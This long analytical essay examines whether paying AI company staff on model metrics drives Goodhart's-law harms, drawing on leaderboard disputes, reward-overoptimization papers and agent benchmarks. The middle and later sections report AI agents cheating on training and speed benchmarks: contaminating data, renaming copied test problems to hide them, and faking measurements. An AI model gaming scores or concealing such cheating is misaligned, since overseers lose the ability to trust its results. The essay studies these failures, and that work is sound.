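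The rumor was easy to believe because Alibaba had launched a 3 billion yuan promotion to attract users to its Qwen app. The app peaked at 73.5 million daily users during the 2026 Spring Festival holiday, about half as many as ByteDance's rival app, Doubao. But the promotion is also a reason the rumored policy would have worked badly. Marketing on that scale could easily outweigh the effect of a better model, so the pay of a researcher rewarded for daily users would depend mostly on other people's decisions. When a measure is this noisy, economic theory recommends tying pay to it only very weakly.

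Alibaba has since combined its model training team and its consumer and business applications in one unit, the Alibaba Token Hub. Managers could now more easily give researchers and app developers the same targets, but the Financial Times does not report that they have done so. Its source expected the new leadership to align model development with cloud and revenue goals. For now, the Qwen case does not meet even the third grade of evidence, because no named source or document shows that the base model team had a goal for daily users.

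### Companions and the seconds people spend with them

Usage of companion chatbots is especially hard to interpret. When someone uses a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, a short conversation usually means the fix worked. Someone who wants company has no task to finish, so a long conversation might mean comfort, dependence or both.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, preferred to measure the length of conversations. Siddiqui and colleagues report that while Musk was promoting "user active seconds", xAI released sexualized AI companions and rolled back its guardrails on sexual material. A person who gets an answer in two minutes adds 120 seconds to xAI's metric and one who spends 40 minutes in a roleplay adds 2,400, whereas OpenAI's count of daily users would include each of them once.

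Common Sense Media (2026) found explicit erotic roleplay with game-like mechanics in Grok's companions. It also found that companions meant for teenagers became less safe the longer a person used them, and eventually answered in the explicit style of the adult ones. If this is right, an engineer who lengthened these conversations would have raised user active seconds and exposed more teenagers to the companions when they were least safe.

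That is a reason to worry about the metric even if nobody's bonus at xAI depended on it. Musk's enthusiasm probably influenced employees, especially since he had begun spending so much time in the office that he sometimes slept there. But while Siddiqui and colleagues describe what Musk championed in meetings, they do not report that xAI used the number in reviews or pay.

Researchers in Meta's elite AI division have complained about a different commercial pressure. They felt that executives were too fixated on using AI to raise short-term revenue, according to New York Times reporting that Platformer summarized in December 2025. Meta said that everyone was getting along. The company has acknowledged that engagement is one of the goals for people who develop its apps, but it said so in response to a Senate inquiry about social media, so the statement is weak evidence about the researchers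 who train its language models.

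## Do AI researchers' careers depend on benchmark scores?

In December 2025, Edwin Chen, the founder and chief executive of Surge AI, said on Lenny's Podcast (*The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*) that researchers at AI laboratories tell his company that climbing the Arena leaderboard is "the only way I'm going to get promoted", even though they expect this to make their model less accurate. The laboratories buy training data and evaluations from Surge. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of anyone who visits its website.

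If the researchers are right, a model's Arena rank is a shared metric, because laboratories also use such scores to decide which version to release. There is good evidence that laboratories choose models this way, but much less that they choose whom to promote this way. Chen's remark is the most direct evidence that they do. Haupt and colleagues treat a whole laboratory as the worker in their theory of benchmark weights, and leave open whether the laboratory passes the pressure on to its staff.

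### A complaint heard secondhand

Chen is well placed to hear such complaints. Lenny's Newsletter's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon* reports that Surge took in more than $1 billion in a year, and that Chen was a research scientist at Google, Facebook and Twitter before he founded it. But he named no laboratory or researcher, and he didn't say how many people told him this. A frustrated employee might also say "the only way" about any goal that counts for a lot in a review.

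Surge AI has a commercial reason to criticize Arena, because Surge pays experts to evaluate models while Arena relies on unpaid volunteers. Surge reported that it checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the rectangular pan is nearly twice as big. Two people who picked answers at random would disagree about half the time, so if Surge's sample is typical, Arena's voters and Surge's staff want very different things from an answer.

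Chen's explanation of why laboratories care about the ranking is plausible. He said business customers ask salespeople why they should buy a model that is only fifth on Arena. A company could then reward researchers for a better rank without believing that rank measures quality. Branford and Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that laboratories with record scores gain praise, citations, downloads and public trust. Some of this presumably also helps the researchers who did the work find their next job, even if their current employer ignores the score.

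No researcher appears to have publicly described such a promotion rule under their own name, so for now it is hearsay. If one did, or if an employer confirmed the rule, it would count as a review criterion, the second grade of evidence. Rankings may also count against people. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained to the Financial Times that the Qwen team had been too focused on them.

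### How votes become a rank

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena can't just rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength R and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B is

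P(A beats B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their contests, and B beats C in 60% of theirs. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. That gives A a 69% chance of beating C, even if the two have never been compared directly. On Arena's published scale, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

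The leading models have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the top model had only a 58% win rate against the one in 20th place, a gap of about 56 rating points, or roughly three per place. Even with thousands or tens of thousands of votes per model, luck can move a model by several places.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

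A company can benefit from this luck if it is allowed to test many versions privately and publish the score of only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some companies had been running such tests. The researchers used data from 2 million Arena contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, and 10 that Google tested. Meta's were on Arena in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and it had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

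The version with the highest score is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky, so its score tends to overstate how good it is. To see how much this matters, the researchers submitted models of their own:

| What they submitted | The two scores | Gap | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,052 and 1,069 | 17 | 4 |
| Two different candidate versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,059 and 1,097 | 38 | 9 |

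If a researcher had needed a score of at least 1,060 for a promotion, they would have qualified with one submission of Aya-Vision-8B but not with the other.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the experiment gave no evidence that Arena had measured them wrongly. That is true, but it doesn't remove the advantage of publishing the luckier score. Hays and colleagues note that Arena does not allow ties in its ranks, so a company that does this moves up several places even when the difference is due to chance.

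The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but reported two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the simulation's result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. That seems a better guide to the effect of luck alone. But at three points per place, 11 points is still nearly four places, and a new model's announcement gets most of its attention in the first few days.

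If a company tests 27 versions that really differ and releases the one voters like best, that version will keep its lead as new votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. It argued that any sizable gain must come from real improvements, but that is true only to the extent that votes reflect a model's quality. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena, in an earlier reply, didn't address how publishing only the best result gives companies an incentive to game the system.

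Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena's data. They finetuned a model on mixtures of examples in which Arena's share rose from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result may not apply to the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge. The experiment is still a clear example of training that raises one score much more than general ability. The researchers estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data that Arena's visitors produced.

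Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that had submitted its own models and suspected that Arena was showing one of them to voters too rarely. LMArena wanted to protect its reputation for fairness. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as Arena had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would limit companies to perhaps three private versions at a time and keep every score permanently public.

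This dispute helps show how companies select models. Singh and colleagues describe developers who finish training with several good candidates, each better at different things, and say a clear lead on a leaderboard like Arena's can decide which one they choose. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, part of a course on training language models, goes further and describes every training decision it covers, including which version to release, as dependent on benchmark numbers. But neither source describes how a company judges the people who make these decisions, so neither provides even the third grade of evidence about staff.

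### Entering the same model twice

A company can benefit from luck even without private tests. Hays and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied companies that openly submit several near-identical models, such as versions saved at slightly different points in the same training run. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the company another chance to rank first by luck. The company gets the credit if one does, and it loses little if the others rank lower.

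An extra copy also changes the competition, because every other model is now compared with it too. This can help or hurt the company, but Hays and colleagues proved that the effect is small when there are many votes. They assumed that all voters judge by the same standard, as Arena's method does, and found that copying still benefited a company whose model had a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. In simulations based on Arena data, adding one or a few copies raised some models substantially. These proofs and simulations show that a company could gain this way, but not that any company has tried it. For an engineer rewarded on rank, submitting a model again would take less effort than almost any other way of gaming the leaderboard.

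One proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. When the votes contradict that ranking, every model involved in the contradiction gets the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company submits identical copies X and Y and ranks X first. If the votes give X 1,190 points and Y 1,215, both receive 1,190. If the votes give X 1,215 and Y 1,190, each keeps its own score. Either way, the company's best score is X's original score, so submitting Y doesn't raise it. This works as long as the company has to rank the copies before it knows which one scored higher by chance.

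The remedy is imperfect because adding Y still changes the contests that X faces. Hays and colleagues proved that any remaining gain from manipulation is at most proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes on each pair of models. Four times as many votes would halve that limit. In their simulations, the method also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when companies made some mistakes ranking their own models.

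You-Rank-We-Rank would not stop companies from choosing among private versions, because the rejected versions never enter the ranking. It also would not help when voters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, because a company would lose nothing by sincerely ranking its most flattering model first.

### Llama 4 and the people who built it

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. A version of one of its models, Maverick, reached second place on Arena after Meta had tested 27 private versions, according to the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Meta had optimized this version for conversation and gave developers a different one to download. Surge AI reported that when someone asked this version for the time, it produced a bulleted list of options with bold text and emojis.

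After complaints, Arena apologized, changed its rules and ranked the version that Meta had released. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version was in 32nd place by April 12, but cautioned that the differences between models' scores were often marginal. The drop of 30 places therefore probably overstates the difference in quality. Still, Meta had one version for the leaderboard and another for developers, and Arena's policy of scoring only publicly available models had failed in this case.

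Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, confirmed in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times that the problem went beyond Arena. He said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was very senior, but he did not run the Llama team, and he was leaving to start his own company after disagreements with Meta about its direction.

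LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". The Decoder, covering the same interview, described a wave of departures from Meta's AI division. The release does seem to have affected careers, but in the opposite direction from Chen's story, since people lost standing after the manipulation became public. It is hard to say how much the manipulation contributed, because many people also considered Llama 4 a flop, and Zuckerberg might have lost confidence in the team over that alone.

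In the quoted remarks, LeCun doesn't mention a bonus, promotion or target rank, so they don't show what the team would have gained if nobody had noticed. Testing 27 versions in a month suggests that somebody at Meta badly wanted a high rank, and it is fair to infer a team goal, which is the third grade of evidence. The case also suggests that a company can punish gaming severely and still fail to prevent it if the punishment comes only after outsiders find the problem.

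### Tencent's Hunyuan

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the Chinese technology group Tencent to lead the rebuilding of its Hunyuan models. He found that the team had been chasing leaderboard rankings and had added related material to its training data, according to LatePost, a Chinese business news outlet. He then shifted the team's focus to how useful the models were in products. By July 2026 the rebuilding had been under way for 300 days, according to 网易's *当一个年轻人空降* (2026).

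Material of this kind can raise a score without making a model much better. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model can answer 60. Its developers add training examples that closely resemble 20 of the other 40, and the score rises to 80. On new questions, the model may still get only about 60% right. Developers can do this without copying the test itself. Branford and Kraft describe a widespread suspicion that companies choose training examples to resemble SWE-Bench, a popular test of programming ability, but they admit that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

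Yao's finding is somewhat credible because he could examine the training data himself. But a new leader looks better if the previous team's scores overstated its models' abilities, and developers can disagree about whether a set of examples teaches a skill or just a test. The finding also doesn't show how Tencent had been judging the team's members. Chasing rankings counts as a team goal, the third grade of evidence, and so does the later turn toward products.

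A good rank still brought Yao public praise. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, based on more than 90,000 real sessions in which 27 models worked as agents. It counts how often a model does something without permission, wrongly attributes a statement or intention to the user, or claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. Tencent's new model, Hy4 Preview, came fifth in the world and first among Chinese models. DoNews' *坐在马化腾身旁的姚顺雨，拿到中国第一* (2026) treated the result as Yao's achievement, less than a month after he also became head of Tencent's AI data department. The columnist interpreted Yao's seat beside Ma Huateng, Tencent's chief executive, at a meeting with provincial officials as a sign that senior management thought highly of him.

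Seating plans are weak evidence about rewards, and the praise came from a journalist. But the column shows how easily people can treat a rank as a judgment of one person, even someone known for turning a team away from rankings. It also shows that a single rank can hide mixed results. Hy4 Preview acted without permission in only 1.47% of sessions, the lowest rate among the Chinese laboratories, but falsely claimed to have finished in 13.24%, compared with an average of about 10%. If Tencent rewarded its engineers for rank, they could work on whichever of these rates was easiest to improve. Even so, an engineer who reduced false claims of success would help users more than one who added emojis to win votes.

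### Leaderboard targets at xAI

According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that outside contractors for xAI had worked on projects to improve Grok's rank on WebDev Arena, a coding leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that people on WebDev Arena ask for a website and vote on which of two anonymous models built the better one. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the tasks on the leaderboard.

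Arena's chief executive said that collecting data through contractors was a normal part of developing a model. That is a reasonable defense if the prompts resemble what people ask for, since training on them should then help a model build better websites. Voters can also see the website, so they are more likely to notice a failure than someone who skims an answer about history. It would be gaming if the contractors had mainly taught Grok to produce pages that look impressive in a short comparison, but AI CERTs' summary of the report doesn't show whether they did.

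This is evidence of a project goal, which is the third grade, and it comes from a secondhand summary. It doesn't show that xAI gave its engineers a target rank or paid anyone more when Grok's rank improved. The engineers did know that Elon Musk was following the scores. When a version of Grok 4.1 reached second place on Arena's text leaderboard with 1,481 points, he shared the result and called it "not bad for now", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grok's 1481 ELO 'Not Bad For Now'*.

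## Does paying staff on the model's metric double the pressure on it?

Paying staff on the model's metric doesn't literally double the pressure on it. In a simple calculation, if a bonus leads engineers to try ten times as many versions of a model, the pressure rises by about 63%, and the model still gets better. Two other effects of the bonus are more worrying. Engineers with a capable model may find easier ways to game the metric, and managers paid on the metric may stop listening to reviewers who say a high-scoring version is bad.

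No published experiment seems to have compared models built by teams paid on the model's metric with models built by teams paid a flat salary. The available evidence comes from probability theory, experiments on reward models, and tests in which researchers told AI agents to raise a score.

### More versions to choose from

Suppose the invented chatbot team trains ten versions of its model and releases the one that scores highest in the votes. Each version's score is its true quality plus a measurement error. Assume quality and error are independent and each follows the standard normal curve, so both average zero and about two-thirds of their values lie between −1 and 1. The highest of the ten scores is then 2.18 on average. Half of that average comes from quality and half from error, because the two vary equally.

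Now the company ties bonuses to votes. The engineers try ten training recipes instead of one, make ten versions with each, and keep the best of the 100.

| Versions | Winning score | True quality of the winner | Error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The winner now scores 63% further above average. The team would need nearly 600 versions to double the original margin. Users are better off, because true quality has also risen by 63%. But the score has become less accurate and now overstates the winner's quality by 1.77 points.

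Even 63% is probably too high. Versions made with the same recipe resemble each other, so 100 of them vary less than assumed in the calculation. Engineers on flat salaries would also try more than one recipe.

They would still need some way to choose between recipes, and using a different metric for this step can correct errors that reusing the first one would miss. Suppose they pick the best version of each recipe by votes, then choose among the ten winners by expert ratings, which are just as noisy but have different errors. The final version's quality is about 1.9, slightly better than before, and the error in its votes falls from 1.77 to about 0.7.

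### When a high score is a bad sign

These results depend on the normal curve, which makes extreme errors very rare, so a version with an outstanding score is usually both good and lucky. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common, an outstanding score may be due only to a large measurement error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm from selecting on a metric depends on how its errors are distributed. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. If the errors are normally distributed, the metric loses its value only very slowly. If the distribution has a thick enough tail, even a metric with a 0.9 correlation to the goal can become counterproductive once a company selects less than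 roughly the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reached a similar result for models trained on a reward in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than it was before training. They then examined two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about reward models of that kind but less so about usage metrics. The share of answers that get a thumbs-up cannot exceed 100%, but a few people who talk to a companion chatbot all night can dominate a measure of total time spent.

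Light-tailed errors are also not enough if the errors depend on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which large errors occur with low true values. Selecting for the metric then drives the true value toward zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

Flattery could create a link of this kind. Suppose one version in 50 is very flattering, which raises its score by a net eight points but lowers its true quality by two. A flattering version will almost always win if there is one. With ten versions, the chance that at least one is flattering is 18%, and the winner's average quality is about 0.5. With 100 versions, the chance is 87%, and the winner's average quality drops to about −1.2, which is worse than if the team had picked a version at random.

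A company could easily miss this in advance. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces its worst answer only 2% of the time, but that answer earns the highest reward. Reward and quality are positively correlated across the model's ordinary output, so the metric looks sound until training makes the worst answer common.

### What experiments on reward models found

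Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a language model against one of them, and checked the results with the gold model.

One method was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. The gold score followed these curves:

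R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here d measures how far optimization has moved the answers from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much a set of probabilities has changed. The coefficient α is the early benefit per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly that benefit disappears.

For best-of-n, d² equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Going from 10 answers to 100 therefore raises d from 1.18 to 1.90, an increase of 61%, close to the 63% in the simpler calculation. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score changes like this:

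| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The peak is at d = α/2β, which corresponds to choosing from about 43 answers in this example. A team that had been choosing from ten would gain a little by choosing from 100 but lose by choosing from 1,000. Gao and his colleagues worked out the best-of-n curve from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

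Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because under that assumption a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the reward model's weakness on unusual answers. If longer answers were better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length after answers become bloated. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before quality fell.

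The setup treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out an important problem. If people themselves prefer flattery, an experiment like this counts flattery as an improvement.

Later experiments found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on grade-school math problems rose and then fell as best-of-n chose from more answers, but a more cautious selection rule prevented the fall.

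The newest scaling law adds the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, for a simplified model, that the gain in true reward can be no larger than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the term with M in it, optimizing harder cannot raise the limit, because the feedback contains too little information about which answers are better.

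More feedback raises the limit that the data sets, but slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Experiments over the same range fitted the predicted dependence on M well, though they too used a model in place of people. A bonus can therefore easily make an AI company's engineers push harder on a reward model without giving them any more evidence about what users need. The extra effort is useful only if their earlier effort had not already exhausted the data.

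In some recent experiments the gap between score and quality became very large:

- *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model whose reward rose as it learned to use more citations and legal jargon. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.
- In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on a checklist of things to include gained five points for coverage and lost 28 for appropriateness. Judges who saw the answers without the checklist preferred the untrained model.
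- Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a weak AI judge to train a model on medical questions. At first, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly satisfied criteria that the weak judge had credited. By the end it rejected 65%.

A stronger judge reduced the problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments but did not solve it. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of medical prompts when it used a checklist, but preferred the original model on 78% when it did not. About 90% of the checklist's weight went to things an answer should contain, so the model learned to write longer answers with more false claims.

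Nobody in these experiments had a bonus at stake, so training alone can push a model past the point where a higher score is good for users. If a company's model is already near that point, a little more pressure from staff could push it past.

### A stronger lever on the metric

In the pay model described earlier, an engineer with incentive strength b puts in bk units of gaming, where k is how much each unit of gaming raises the metric. Doubling either b or k therefore doubles the gaming, and doubling both quadruples it.

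The effect on the metric is larger still, because each unit of gaming also moves the metric by k. Suppose b is 1/2 and each unit of gaming does 1/4 of a unit of harm. If k is 1, the metric is 1 and true value is 0.375. If better tools raise k to 4 while the engineer's contract and greed stay the same, the metric rises to 8.5 and true value falls to zero.

A small change of wording can greatly raise a model's score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI judge checked whether another model had explained product defects well. After a revised prompt led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate rose from 23% to 80%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

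Better tools can also make honest work easier. An engineer whose assistant finds real bugs in minutes has less need to game the metric, and if useful work gets easier as fast as gaming does, the balance between them need not get worse. So the prediction that capable models will make shared metrics more dangerous depends on whether gaming gets easier faster than useful work does. Experiments with AI agents offer some evidence on this.

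### When the engineers are AI agents

An agent that trains a model to a target score is the purest case of a shared metric, because people judge the agent and the model by the same number. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small language model, a benchmark, one graphics processor and ten hours to train the model to score as high as possible. The agents could choose their own methods and data, but could not train on the test questions or substitute another model.

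The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained for general use. (*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that another agent system had reached 32.9% by November 2026.) The agents sometimes beat the developers on a narrow target. One trained a Google model to score 89% at using software functions. Google's own version scored 67%, but Google had wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent only had to raise this one score.

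Some agents cheated. An AI judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for contaminating its training data in 12 of 84 runs, more than any other agent. In one case it copied test problems and renamed the functions, apparently to hide where they came from. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Not every violation was deliberate. One benchmark's test questions were stored online under the label "train", and an agent repeatedly used them without seeming to notice that they were test questions.

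Rank and colleagues report that the most capable agent broke the rules most often, and suggest that capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That would fit a rising k. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations, so capable agents did not always cheat.

*PostTrainBench* gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, so a run gained nothing by cheating if the judge noticed. An engineer whose bonus depends on the score might be less strict. Suppose she has ten agents attempt the same task and keeps the model with the highest score. If each agent has a one in seven chance of cheating, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them cheats. Since cheating raises the score, she will probably keep that agent's model, even though she didn't cheat or ask any agent to.

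The agents in *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) instead had two hours to make a language model answer faster without losing more than 5% of its accuracy on a set of questions. The score was the speedup over a basic setup, so it had no upper limit. Of 180 runs by 15 agent configurations, 117 passed every check, and a judge flagged 11 for breaking the rules. One server's reported speed was 118 million tokens per second because the agent had subverted the measurement. That server still passed the accuracy test, with 122 correct answers when it needed at least 121.6.

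The best agent achieved an average speedup of 8.1 times, while a simple automatic search through the software's documented settings achieved 11.5 times in the same two hours. The search also chose whatever scored best, but it could only adjust settings and couldn't fake a measurement. This supports the idea that selection is fairly safe when the selector can't game the score. Giving agents more time didn't help much. Claude Opus 4.5's average speedup was 3.4 times with two hours and 3.2 times with eight, partly because more of the long runs failed or were flagged, though the difference is well within the noise.

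Newer agents still cheat. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten kinds of task that left opportunities to cheat, such as a colleague's finished work in a folder the agent could open. Overall cheating rates for nine current agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

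Instructions affect how often agents cheat. In preliminary tests for *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers removed the rules against specific kinds of cheating from the *PostTrainBench* prompt, and agents then cheated in four of five runs. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder could greatly reduce cheating, but not reliably.

AI agents have no salaries or careers, so these results are weak evidence about how human engineers respond to bonuses. They do show that a company can create the same pressure without tying anyone's pay to the metric. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy for a bad measure was a fixed wage. That remedy can't work on an agent told to maximize a score, so the company would have to change the instruction.

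### Losing the people who say no

Reviewers who do not depend on the metric can stop a bad version that scores well. Suppose they catch 70% of bad versions. If executives never overrule them, the company releases the other 30%. If executives overrule them nine times in ten, the company releases 93% of bad versions, made up of the 30% that the reviewers missed and 63% that they caught but executives approved anyway.

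Bad versions are then about three times as likely to get through, and nothing improves in return. That already makes the lost check worse than the extra selection in the first example, which raised quality. But when flattery is a winning strategy, selection does serious damage too. The two effects combine like this, if the company keeps its old model whenever it rejects a new one:

| Versions to choose from | Chance of releasing a flattering version if executives never overrule reviewers | Chance if they overrule them nine times in ten |
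|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 17% |
| 100 | 26% | 81% |

In this example, choosing from 100 versions raises the risk almost fivefold, and ignoring the reviewers raises it threefold. But ignoring the reviewers probably matters more in practice, because their check determines whether anyone finds out that selection has gone too far.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, when a weak judge supplied the reward, the training score was highest at or near the end of the run, but the stronger panel's score had peaked midway and begun to decline. A team that watched only the training score would have seen no reason to stop. With the panel's score, it could have gone back to the best version, and the training would have done little harm.

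The check has to be independent to be of much use. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores from a judge in the same model family as the one that supplied the reward also showed that answers had got worse, but by less than outside judges' scores did. Similarly, a manager whose bonus depends on votes may sincerely believe that a popular version is good and find a reviewer's vague unease unconvincing. OpenAI overruled such unease in April 2025, although nothing published shows that pay influenced the decision.

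A company can also lose criticism long before a release. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that their paper stalled while one of them worked at Google, because it named YouTube among the platforms that optimize for engagement. Some of Google's reviewers would accept the passage if it named only other companies' platforms.

Overruling reviewers is sometimes right. Suppose five of every 100 versions are bad, and reviewers object to 70% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. On average they will raise 13 objections, more than nine of them to good versions. An executive who overrules most objections will usually be right, and may come to see the reviewers as a nuisance. Whether overruling them is sensible depends on how much worse it is to release a bad version than to delay a good one. A bonus tied to the metric distorts that judgment, because the executive loses money from every delay but may lose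 nothing when a flattering model harms its users.

### When sharing a metric is harmless or useful

A metric can be wrong without being dangerous. Wahi gives the example of a score that overstates every answer by the same amount. If three versions deserve 5, 6 and 7 points and users' votes give them 7, 8 and 9, the best version still wins, no matter how many versions the team tries or how large its bonus is. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise says that a fixed bias in an AI judge cannot make true quality fall while the measured score rises. That can only happen if the metric favors some versions over others for reasons other than quality.

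Independent, light-tailed errors are fairly harmless too, as the first calculation showed. In that case, a bonus can encourage engineers to try more ideas and discard the weak ones, as its supporters hope.

Sharing a metric is also safer when the metric is hard to game. The automatic search in *INFERENCEBENCH* could push for speed as hard as possible because it could only change legitimate settings, and its final setup still had to pass an accuracy test. A team that makes software faster could probably accept a bonus for speed under the same conditions, as long as someone else controls the measurement.

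Finally, paying staff on a different metric from the model's may be worse. If a company trains its model on expert ratings of accuracy but promotes engineers for the model's leaderboard rank, the engineers have a reason to weaken the training for accuracy when that would raise the rank. Promoting them on the expert ratings instead would put more pressure on those ratings, but it would remove that incentive.

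## Is pay the cause, or would the same models have been released anyway?

A company can pay its engineers on the metric its model optimizes and still release a bad model for unrelated reasons. Pay caused the release only if the company would have held the model back had it paid the same people differently. Without a published comparison of release decisions under different pay, researchers can ask what else could explain a release and what evidence would distinguish that explanation from the effect of pay.

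Several causes can also work at once. Suppose an executive at the invented chatbot company releases a doubtful version whenever her reasons for it outweigh the reviewers' objections. Pressure from competitors counts for 4, her faith in users' votes for 3 and her bonus for 2. If the objections weigh 6, she releases the model with or without the bonus. If they weigh 8, she releases it only with the bonus, because her other reasons add up to 7. Pay could therefore make no difference to most releases and still decide the close cases.

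### Other ways to get a flattering chatbot

Training on approval can produce flattery even when nobody's pay depends on approval, just as the reward-model experiments went wrong with no bonus at stake. That explains how a model becomes flattering, but people at the company still decide how much weight approval gets in training and which version to release. To find out whether pay affects those decisions, a company would have to keep the training method fixed and change how it pays the decision-makers, and no such test is public.

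Perhaps executives are responsible for the releases and the engineers' pay hardly matters. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o although the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had doubts about it. If staff want to hold a version back and executives release it anyway, the staff's bonuses can't be the reason, though the executives' own rewards might be. To find out, we would need a record of who argued for and against the release and how the company paid each of them. The public record of the April update includes some of the arguments but not the pay.

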